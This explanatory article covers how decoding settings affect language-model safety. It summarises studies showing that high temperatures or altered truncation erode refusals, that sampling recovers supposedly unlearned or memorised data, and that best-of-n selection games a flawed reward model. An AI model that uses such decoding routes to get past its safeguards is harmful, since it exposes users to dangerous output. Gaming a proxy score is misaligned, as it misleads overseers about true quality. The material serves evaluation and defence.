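Raising the temperature prevents many loops but also makes refusals less reliable. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, usually with one of a few stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". A refusal still depends on the decoder picking such a phrase from the model's probabilities, so settings that add variety to a story can also change whether the model refuses.

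Suppose that, for a harmful request, the first token begins a refusal with probability 0.95 and an answer with probability 0.05. Greedy decoding always refuses. Sampling at temperature T raises the odds in favour of refusing to the power 1/T, so odds of 19 to 1 become 361 to 1 at T = 0.5 and about 4.4 to 1 at T = 2. The table shows the resulting chance of an answer, first when one token has the whole 5% and then when ten tokens have 0.5% each.

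| Temperature | One answer opening | Ten answer openings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 23% |
| 2 | 19% | 42% |

High temperatures make a type of response more likely if it has many improbable variants. Answers can begin in many ways, whereas refusals tend to share one wording, so the last column is probably closer to how real models behave.

Truncation can turn this gradual change into a sudden one. For example, a decoder might apply temperature first and then top-p with p = 0.9. If the refusal token has 95% of the probability at T = 1, top-p removes every token that could begin an answer. At T = 1.5, if the only alternative is a single token that begins an answer, the refusal token's share falls to 88%, which is below the 90% threshold, so top-p keeps the answer token as well.

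### Why the first few tokens matter so much

This arithmetic assumes that the first token determines whether the model refuses, which is roughly true of many models. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared base and safety-trained versions of the Gemma and Llama 2 models and found that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response. Once a response has begun to answer the request, the training does little to stop it.

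Deeper training would give the model more chances to stop. If a model had a 10% chance of breaking off before each sentence of a 20-sentence harmful answer, it would complete only about 12% of such answers, however they began.

Researchers have since tried to train models in this way. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe responses at each of the first 128 positions. Training in stages suppressed them about three times as strongly in total as standard preference training, and 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded. The model's internal state may already hold the information this requires. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harmfulness in the internal state become clearer as a response continues, although the generated tokens barely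 reflect them.

Reasoning models complicate this because they write a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same models with and without this reasoning. On 313 harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model failed to refuse 3.1% of the time without reasoning and 70.9% of the time with it. After they trained the model to decide whether to refuse before reasoning, it failed only 3.4% of the time with reasoning on.

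Models trained by this method still generally failed more often at higher temperatures. On a harder set of requests designed to get around refusals, failures rose sharply above a temperature of 0.8. Changing top-p or top-k had a milder effect.

### How many refusals survive a high temperature?

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how often sampling preserves a refusal that greedy decoding would give. They ran seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse. For each prompt, they generated one greedy response and ten samples at each of three temperatures, with a limit of 128 tokens per response. Three classifiers judged each response, and it counted as a refusal if at least two classified it as one.

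At a temperature of 2, an average of 91.9% of samples preserved the greedy refusal. The figure ranged from 84.0% for Qwen3.8-27B, the largest model, on one benchmark to 97.9% for Gemma-4-12B on another. The remaining samples include gibberish as well as answers. The researchers therefore also counted the greedily refused prompts for which at least one of the ten samples was a coherent non-refusal:

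| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

The non-refusals in the first column come from the learned distribution, because a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged before truncation. They do not appear under greedy decoding. The increases in the other two columns come from the decoder. If the same prompts are vulnerable at both temperatures, more than half of the prompts affected at a temperature of 2 for Qwen2.5-7B would also be affected at 1.

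The risk of a non-refusal is concentrated in a minority of prompts. At a temperature of 1, Qwen2.5-7B lost about 5.5% of its refusals, and ten samples per prompt produced at least one non-refusal for 17% of prompts. If every prompt had carried the same risk, that figure would have been about 43%.

When a model stops refusing a request, its answer is not always harmful, because models also refuse harmless requests. One of the benchmarks pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones, and Qwen3.5-9B refused 128 of the 200 under greedy decoding, so at least 28 of its refusals were mistaken. When the greedy response was neither a refusal nor harmful, sampling at a temperature of 2 rarely produced a harmful response (0.7% to 1.4% of samples).

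The results also depend on truncation. Six of the models used their default or recommended settings. Llama's default, top-p with p = 0.9, produced gibberish in 99.97% of samples at a temperature of 2, so Howard and colleagues gave it a stricter truncation rule. Better truncation makes high temperatures usable, but it also makes the model's answers coherent when it fails to refuse. Earlier work that they cite also found that changes to decoding alone can weaken a model's safeguards.

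### Checking for a refusal before sampling

Their remedy, refusal-gated decoding, uses greedy decoding to decide whether to refuse and sampling for everything else:

1. Decode up to three tokens greedily, and compare the text after each one with a list of the model's usual refusal openings.
2. If the text no longer matches any of them, discard it and sample a fresh response to the original prompt at the chosen temperature.
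3. If it still matches after three tokens, continue greedily and return the finished refusal. If the match breaks later, discard the text and sample as in step 2.

A short check is enough because refusals are so uniform. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful requests on one benchmark, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". At a temperature of 2, 43% of samples for prompts it had refused under greedy decoding differed from the greedy opening within the first four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal.

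At a temperature of 2, the method raised the average share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts that got at least one non-refusal in ten samples was 14.5% to 38.2% without the method and 1.5% to 11.9% with it. The method still used ordinary sampling for at least 98.1% of the prompts that the model would not refuse under greedy decoding. The median response to these prompts took 2.2% to 4.3% longer, whereas generating a full greedy response first would nearly double the time.

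A second version cuts the delay to at most 0.5%. It uses a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, whether greedy decoding would refuse. The classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen non-refused one more than 99% of the time. Whether greedy decoding refuses is therefore largely determined before the model produces its first word, but sampling at a high temperature can still change the outcome.

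Most of the remaining failures come from refusals with unusual openings that aren't on the list. The check lets sampling proceed for 20% of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals, compared with 2.5% of Llama's. Most of the resulting samples are still refusals.

The method cannot improve on the model's greedy behaviour. It offers no protection when greedy decoding would answer a harmful request, and it preserves mistaken refusals along with correct ones. This limits its benefit. With Llama at a temperature of 2, the method raised the share of prompts handled as the benchmarks require by only 1.1 to 2.2 percentage points.

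### Does a higher temperature always mean more harmful answers?

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often a model's decision on a prompt changes at all. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt under 20 settings (four temperatures from 0 to 1, each with five random seeds), with no truncation. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of prompts that received more than one label.

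| Model | Five greedy runs | Five runs at T = 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Many of these changes are between refusal and partial compliance. The average across all 20 runs is 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% if partial compliance counts as full compliance, and 11.4% if it counts as refusal. In a closer study of Llama, decisions varied most on subjects where it is unclear whether the model should refuse. Decisions were unstable, meaning that the most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 responses, for 89% of requests about copyrighted material and none about self-harm.

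Full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1, even though decisions varied most there. Larsen suggests that some responses at this temperature were too incoherent to count as compliance. This is plausible when sampling is not truncated, but the study does not test it.

Part of the explanation may simply be that sampling makes decisions less certain in both directions. Suppose a model would answer each of ten borderline requests with probability 0.6. With greedy decoding, it answers all ten, while with sampling at a temperature of 1 it answers six on average. For ten other requests with a probability of 0.4, it answers none with greedy decoding and four on average with sampling. Whether sampling raises or lowers total compliance depends on how many requests lie on each side of 0.5. The two studies are compatible because Howard and colleagues measured only prompts that the model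 refuses under greedy decoding, and sampling can only reduce refusals among these.

Larsen also checked how often a single response agrees with the majority label of five. For Llama, one greedy response did so in 98.7% of cases, compared with 90.3% at a temperature of 1. This is a lenient standard, because if four responses refuse and the fifth gives dangerous instructions, a test that samples one of the refusals agrees with the majority but misses the danger.

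The effect of temperature also differs between model families. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested small Llama and Mistral models on 440 unsafe instructions, before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased the average share of instructions that the Llama-based models followed, but had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based ones.

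Even for Llama, the temperature effect was small compared with the variation between training runs. Five models fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds gave overlapping results at the two temperatures, so a researcher who had trained only one might have reached the opposite conclusion. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score at a temperature of 0.7 ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Fine-tuning substantially increased harmfulness in every case, although the data contained nothing harmful. For these models, changes to the weights affected harmfulness more than temperature did.

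### Temperature and the security of generated code

Sampling settings also affect whether models write code with security flaws, a failure that doesn't involve refusal. In *DeepGuard*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained code models to avoid common vulnerabilities, such as database queries that an attacker can alter. They then had one of these models, Seed-Coder-8B, complete programs at three temperatures.

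| Temperature | Correct | Secure, among correct programs | Both correct and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.6% | 93.2% | 80.7% |
| 0.4 | 82.2% | 90.8% | 74.7% |
| 0.8 | 77.7% | 88.8% | 68.9% |

The share of programs that are both correct and secure fell by 11.8 points between the lowest and highest temperatures, mostly because fewer programs were correct. If security among correct programs had stayed at 93.2%, the share would still have fallen by 8.3 points, so reduced security accounts for about 3.4 points.

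The total effect of temperature is still about as large as the benefit of the security method. For another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the method raised the share of correct and secure programs from 69.6% to 80.8%. A developer who applied the method but also raised the temperature could lose most of the gain. The evidence is narrow because the benchmark has only 18 programming scenarios and Huang and colleagues report the effect of temperature for one model.

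### When the serving software is at fault

All these comparisons assume that the decoder receives the probabilities the model has learned. Serving software calculates these probabilities from the model's weights on specialised chips, and can get them wrong.

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving users nonsensical answers, and Gizmodo reported that they were posting screenshots. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the fault to a software optimisation introduced that day. Inference kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations, gave incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics processors, so the system chose slightly wrong numbers for its tokens and the words no longer made sense together. OpenAI resolved the problem by correcting the software.

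The learned distribution and the sampling settings may both have been correct. The sampling test from the first section would have misled an investigator here, because samples from the faulty software would have looked like evidence of a badly trained model. A better check is to run the same weights with the same settings on different hardware or an earlier version of the software. If the fault disappears, the serving software caused it.

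Anthropic had a similar problem with its Claude models in August and September 2025. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping bugs:

- A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour.
- A misconfiguration on some servers corrupted the generation of tokens for several models.
- A compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chips, mistranslated the step that finds the k most probable tokens. This affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

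The third bug was in the decoder. It affected top-k truncation, which has to identify the most probable tokens correctly. A fault like this can remove the most probable token, and if that token would begin a refusal, the decoder can no longer select it.

Anthropic attributed the degraded answers entirely to these bugs, which were hard to find because each produced different symptoms on different hardware. Its public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), records the problem as resolved on 17 September.

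### Different answers at temperature zero

Serving software can also change outputs when it is working correctly. At a temperature of zero, decoding is greedy, so the same prompt should always produce the same response, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that commercial services often return different responses.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, with three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model performs vast numbers of such additions for every token.

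The order of the additions often depends on other users' requests, because servers process many requests together in batches and the software may divide the additions differently for batches of different sizes. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times.

Such differences rarely matter unless two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, so that greedy decoding picks "butter" and the rest of the text may diverge. The paper also cites earlier work in which accuracy on the same tests varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

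Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses (described in tianpan.co, 2026). The responses were identical until around the 103rd token. This suggests that rounding should seldom reverse a clear refusal, because models usually refuse or comply long before the hundredth token, and a refusal that is 95% probable at the first token is far from a tie. Rounding is more likely to change the response to a borderline request, where refusing and complying can be nearly tied at the first token.

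Larsen's greedy runs give a rough idea of the size of the effect. All five responses were identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama but only 17.6% with Qwen2.5. The labels changed for only 5.1% and 9.2% of prompts, respectively, so most differences in wording did not alter the decision.

Some of these changes came from the judge. When a model's five responses to a prompt were identical, Claude still gave them different labels for 9 of 154 prompts with Qwen2.5 and 1 of 643 with Llama. Rounding alone therefore probably changes fewer than the 5% to 12% of decisions that changed under greedy decoding.

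Rounding also affects refusal-gated decoding, which relies on greedy decoding giving the same result each time. Howard and colleagues note that their serving software occasionally produced a different greedy opening during the check than in the original run.

Engineers can remove this variation. Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and Joshi and colleagues report that such kernels make repeated outputs identical. The kernels run more slowly, but Joshi and colleagues oppose making them the default for another reason: a repeatable response is still one of many the model could give.

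## What unwanted outputs does greedy testing fail to show?

Greedy decoding returns a single output for each prompt, so a greedy test doesn't show the rest of the learned distribution. Suppose a model should not reveal a certain name. Its most probable first token has a probability of 20% and begins the reply "I don't know". Another 16 first tokens have a probability of 5% each, and all of them lead to the name. Greedy decoding never reveals the name, but plain sampling reveals it 80% of the time.

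Repeated sampling can find such a fault. If an unwanted output has probability p, a single sample avoids it with probability 1 − p. The samples are independent, so all k of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^k. The remaining probability is the chance of seeing it at least once:

P(at least once in k samples) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 1% and k = 100, the chance of at least one unwanted output is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The average number of unwanted outputs in 100 samples is one, but some batches contain several and others none.

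| Probability per sample | 100 samples | 10,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

### Unlearning

Unlearning means training a model to forget given material, such as private data or hazardous knowledge, while keeping its other abilities. Retraining a large model from scratch without the material takes too much compute, so most methods train the finished model further to make the material less probable. Benchmarks usually check the result with greedy decoding.

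In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) tested a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The model appeared to have forgotten them under greedy decoding, but some sampled outputs still contained correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the probability of a leak was above 10%.

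That bound is a statistical upper limit, not a measured rate. If no sample leaked, the 95% confidence bound would be 14% after 20 samples and 0.3% after 1,024, so the 38% partly reflects how many samples the researchers drew. Their closer study of a single question, with 1,024 responses per model, is easier to interpret. In that study, pairs of unlearning methods with identical greedy scores produced clearly different ranges of sampled answers.

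Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leaks accumulate over repeated attempts. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k responses. If each response either leaks or does not, this is the k-sample formula averaged over all questions. They tested about ten existing methods on three benchmarks:

- TOFU asks about 200 invented authors, 20 of whom the model must forget.
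- MUSE-News asks about BBC news articles.
- WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology.

The table shows leak@k on TOFU for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model under plain sampling. A classifier judged whether each response contained the correct answer. Gradient difference lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten while training the model on the other answers. NPO lowers that probability more gently, and BLUR-NPO is a later variant.

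| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 79.1% | 88.6% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 57.0% | 72.5% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 43.7% | 55.2% |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 50.8% | 62.2% |

The last row is the baseline for the others and shows a model retrained without the 20 authors. It still produced a correct answer to 62.2% of the questions within 128 attempts, presumably by guessing details such as an author's genre. On MUSE-News, a retrained model even guessed the new number of a Polish bus route within 64 samples. Only the excess over the retrained model is evidence of remembered material. At 128 samples, that excess is about 12 points for NPO, and BLUR-NPO has none.

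The risk also varies between questions. If every answer had the same 20.6% chance of leaking in each NPO sample, eight samples per question would have revealed 84% of the answers instead of 47.6%.

Averages over samples hide this variation and make the decoder seem to matter little. NPO leaked on 19.0% of questions under greedy decoding and in 20.5% of samples. These rates are close because two changes almost cancelled out: sampling raised the leak rate from 0% to 10.7% on questions that were safe under greedy decoding, and lowered it from 100% to 62.4% on questions that had leaked.

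### Why one token can release the rest

To see how leaks begin, Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 500 samples for each of several MUSE-News questions and examined the ones that leaked. The answer to one question was £45.50, the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland. After the pound sign, the model gave the correct first digit a probability of only 18%. After that digit, the probability of the next correct token rose to 64%, and then to 86% by the end of the price. Only two samples leaked this answer, so the figures are rough.

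By the chain rule, the probability of a whole answer is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If unlearning lowers only the first token's probability, greedy decoding picks a different token and the answer seems to be gone. But if a sampler happens to draw the original first token, the rest of the answer is almost as likely as it was before unlearning. Safety training has a similar weakness, since it mainly changes the first few tokens of a response.

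This also helps explain why top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. On TOFU, a top-p of 0.2 kept leakage nearly constant as the number of samples grew, even at a temperature of 1. With that setting, the decoder keeps only the top token whenever its probability is at least 20%, so it often chooses the same token as greedy decoding would. With a top-p of 1, leakage grew with the number of samples even at a temperature of 0.2.

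Scholten and colleagues proposed training the model to give less varied answers about the forgotten material, and setting the temperature to zero whenever the model is confident. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested the training part on TOFU, where it leaked slightly more than ordinary NPO, with 76.4% leakage after 128 samples. Their own method repeatedly samples from the model during unlearning and adds any leaks to the material to be forgotten, which reduced leakage after 128 samples to 4.1%.

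That is far below the retrained model's 62.2%, but a lower score does not necessarily mean better forgetting. A model that answers correctly less often than one that never learned the material either no longer attempts these questions or still has some information about which answers to avoid. On WMDP, NPO showed no increase in leakage because it had damaged the model so badly that the output was gibberish.

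### Measuring memorised text with a search

Models also memorise parts of their training data, which matters for privacy and copyright. In the standard test, researchers give the model the start of a training passage, decode greedily and check whether the output matches the rest word for word.

Greedy testing can miss memorised text, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) shows. Given 50 tokens of *The Great Gatsby*, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model produced the exact next 50 tokens in 14.3% of samples. Greedy decoding produced a slightly different version, which had a probability of 14.8%, so the standard test counted the passage as not memorised.

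A model can compute the probability of one exact continuation in a single pass over the known text. The total probability of near-copies is harder to compute, because allowing even two replaced tokens out of 50 gives more than a trillion variants. Estimating it by sampling can take around 100,000 samples per passage.

Cooper and colleagues use beam search instead. In earlier sections, beam search chose the text that a user reads, but here it measures the distribution:

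1. Keep the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, considering only the model's top 40 tokens.
2. After 50 tokens, collect up to 800 finished continuations with their exact probabilities.
3. Add up the probabilities of those within five token edits of the training text.

The sum is a lower bound on the probability of a near-copy, because the search may have discarded others. Calculating it takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. For the *Gatsby* passage, the bound was 71.6%, five times the probability of the exact text.

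The method works because memorised text stays close to the top of the model's rankings. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if its probability is at least 0.1%. A token that is not the model's first choice has a probability of at most 50%, so ten such tokens would bring the passage's probability below 0.1% (0.5¹⁰ is just under 0.1%). An extractable 50-token continuation can therefore contain at most nine of them. Beam search tends to return many similar outputs, which is usually a drawback but is useful here.

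They applied the method to passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in the training data of OLMo 2 32B.

| Test | Exact copies | Near-copies included |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The standard test found less than a quarter of the passages that the broadest one did. On articles written after the model's training, all the rates stayed near zero. With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages became extractable only when near-copies counted, with an average probability of 8.6%. Many of the near-copies differed from the book only in spelling, punctuation or minor wording. For 1,289 of the passages, the exact text had a probability of zero because top-k truncation had removed one of its tokens. These probabilities therefore depend on the decoder as well as the learned distribution.

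### Harmful answers in thousands of samples

Safety tests with few samples can also miss rare harmful answers, because refusals vary between samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful queries. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. With 10,000 samples per query at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B matched Llama's 1.6% under greedy decoding but reached only 63.9% with repeated sampling.

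An automated judge labelled the answers, and its mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of queries whose answers were all safe. The exact percentages are therefore accurate only if the judge's false alarm rate is very low.

Drawing 10,000 samples for every query is also expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, which draws from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how probable it is under the original model:

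estimated risk = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × P(answer | original model) / P(answer | altered model)]

If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, the estimates matched those from direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

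### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Importance sampling estimates the risk of a known query, but a deployed model also receives queries that nobody has tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts how likely the riskiest of these are to produce unwanted behaviour. It starts from each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to the query shows the behaviour. These probabilities differ even when every response in a test is harmless, and the highest ones indicate how high the probabilities would go in a larger set of queries.

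The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, Jones and colleagues assume that:

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−a)

The constants a and c are estimated from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Suppose Q is 10⁻⁸ for one query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for one in 1,000. The exponent halves when n increases tenfold, so the forecast is 10⁻² for one query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A behaviour that a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss could then appear in a tenth of the responses to the worst query in a deployment of 100,000 queries.

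To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured the probability that Claude models would give specific harmful information in response. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the worst query, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the test queries instead of just those with the highest probabilities.

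They also forecast the chance that at least one of n different queries succeeds. This extends the k-sample formula to queries with unequal probabilities:

P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The chance that at least one of many queries produces an unwanted output can be high even if no single query is likely to. Forecasts of this chance from 1,000 test queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

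The tests covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation. Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean a factor of a million. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, which may not hold if attackers adapt to the model.

Greedy decoding can still reveal rare failures if the test varies the prompt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used greedy decoding to estimate how often randomly generated prompts cause extremely long or repetitive outputs. The method works in stages, so it never has to measure a very rare event directly. If 10% of prompts pass a first threshold, 10% of prompts like those pass a second and 10% of the next group pass a third, the final probability is 0.1%. As few as 200 evaluations were enough. The prompts are artificial strings of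 tokens, so the results are useful for comparing models but do not predict how often real users would see these failures.

### Can a fault that never appears do harm?

One could object that an output does no harm if the deployed decoder never produces it. If a company always uses greedy decoding, a leak that appears only with sampling will not reach its users. Even with sampling, some outputs are too unlikely to matter.

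Research on memorised books supports the second point. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gives to passages of *The Da Vinci Code* with those it gives to a newer book by the same author, which the model cannot have memorised. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the older book. But only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% with near-copies included. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to be likely to appear, which at a thousand per second would take almost seven times the age of the universe.

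Most of the faults in this section are far more probable than that, and most chat products do sample. Angell and colleagues consider a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, which averages one harmful answer a day. They treat at least one every day as nearly certain, but the k-sample formula gives a 63% chance of at least one in a single day and 99.9% in a week. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a query's wording can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an output that is rare for the tested wording may be common for another.

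The decoder can also change after testing. A company may adjust its settings, and anyone who downloads an open model can choose their own. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to forget the postcodes of invented people. Under greedy decoding it appeared to have forgotten all of them, but a different decoding rule recovered about 97%. The same rule recovered nothing beyond chance from a model that had never seen the postcodes, so the information must have come from the first model's probabilities. The test covered only five people's postcodes, and the rule requires access to the model's probabilities, which users of a chat product normally don't have.

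A model may retain information that its output probabilities no longer reveal. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, unlearning mainly made the model's output layer insensitive to the targeted material, much of which could still be recovered from the model's internal state.

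## Does picking the best of many samples create misbehaviour?

Repeated sampling exposes rare outputs, which is useful in testing. A deployed product that uses best-of-n also samples repeatedly, so a rare bad output reaches the user whenever it is among the n samples and the scorer rates it highest.

### How selection changes the probabilities

Suppose that no two outputs have the same score. For a given output y, let F be the share of the model's plain samples that score lower than y. Best-of-n returns y if one sample is y and the other n − 1 all score lower. Any of the n samples could be y, so:

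P(best-of-n returns y) ≈ P(y) × n × F^(n−1)

Selection thus multiplies the probability of each output by n × F^(n−1). For n = 16, this factor is close to 16 for the highest-scoring outputs and about 1/2,000 for an output in the middle of the ranking. Outputs in roughly the top 17% become more probable, and the rest become less probable.

The formula ignores the possibility that y appears more than once among the samples, so it is accurate only when y is rare. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact rule:

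P(best-of-n returns y) = (F + P(y))^n − F^n

This is the chance that no sample scores higher than y, minus the chance that every sample scores lower.

Researchers measure how far selection moves the distribution with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is an average over the outputs that best-of-n returns:

KL = average of log [P(y) under best-of-n / P(y) under plain sampling]

A KL divergence of zero means that the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For rare outputs, the ratio is n × F^(n−1), and its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log F. Among selected outputs, log F averages −1/n, which gives:

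KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives a KL divergence of about 1.84 nats. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If a model has two equally probable outputs, the true KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

### A scorer that rates the empty answer highest

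In the 1,000-answer model from the first section, the empty answer has a probability of 0.2%. If the scorer wrongly rates it above every good answer, the exact rule gives it a probability of 1 − 0.998^n. Best-of-n then returns it 3% of the time at n = 16 and 63% of the time at n = 500. (The approximate formula would give 37% at n = 500, because batches of that size often contain more than one empty answer.)

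Selection also has benefits, as a small extension of the example shows. Suppose the true quality of the good answers runs from 0.001 to 1 in equal steps and the empty answer has quality 0. The proxy score equals the true quality of every good answer but is slightly above 1 for the empty answer.

| n | Average proxy score | Average true quality | Empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2% |
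| 16 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 3% |
| 22 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 18% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 63% |

Up to n = 22, larger batches raise true quality because they contain better good answers. Beyond that, the good answers have little room to improve, and the growing number of empty answers outweighs the gain. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who monitored only that score would see steady progress. Checking the scorer on plain samples might not reveal the problem, since 100 plain samples have an 82% chance of including no empty answer.

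### Measuring the decline

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in real language models. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 90,000 pairs of answers. When they applied best-of-n with each proxy, the proxy score kept rising as n grew, while the gold score rose and then fell.

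A simple formula fits the gain in gold score over plain sampling:

gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL

The constant α reflects how much selection helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the benefit fades. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores.

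They also show that random error alone need not cause a decline in quality. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality. When quality and noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score corresponds to an average gain of half a point in quality. Selecting for a higher score therefore improves quality by less than the score suggests, but never lowers expected quality. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as the one in the example, where a worthless answer gets the highest score.

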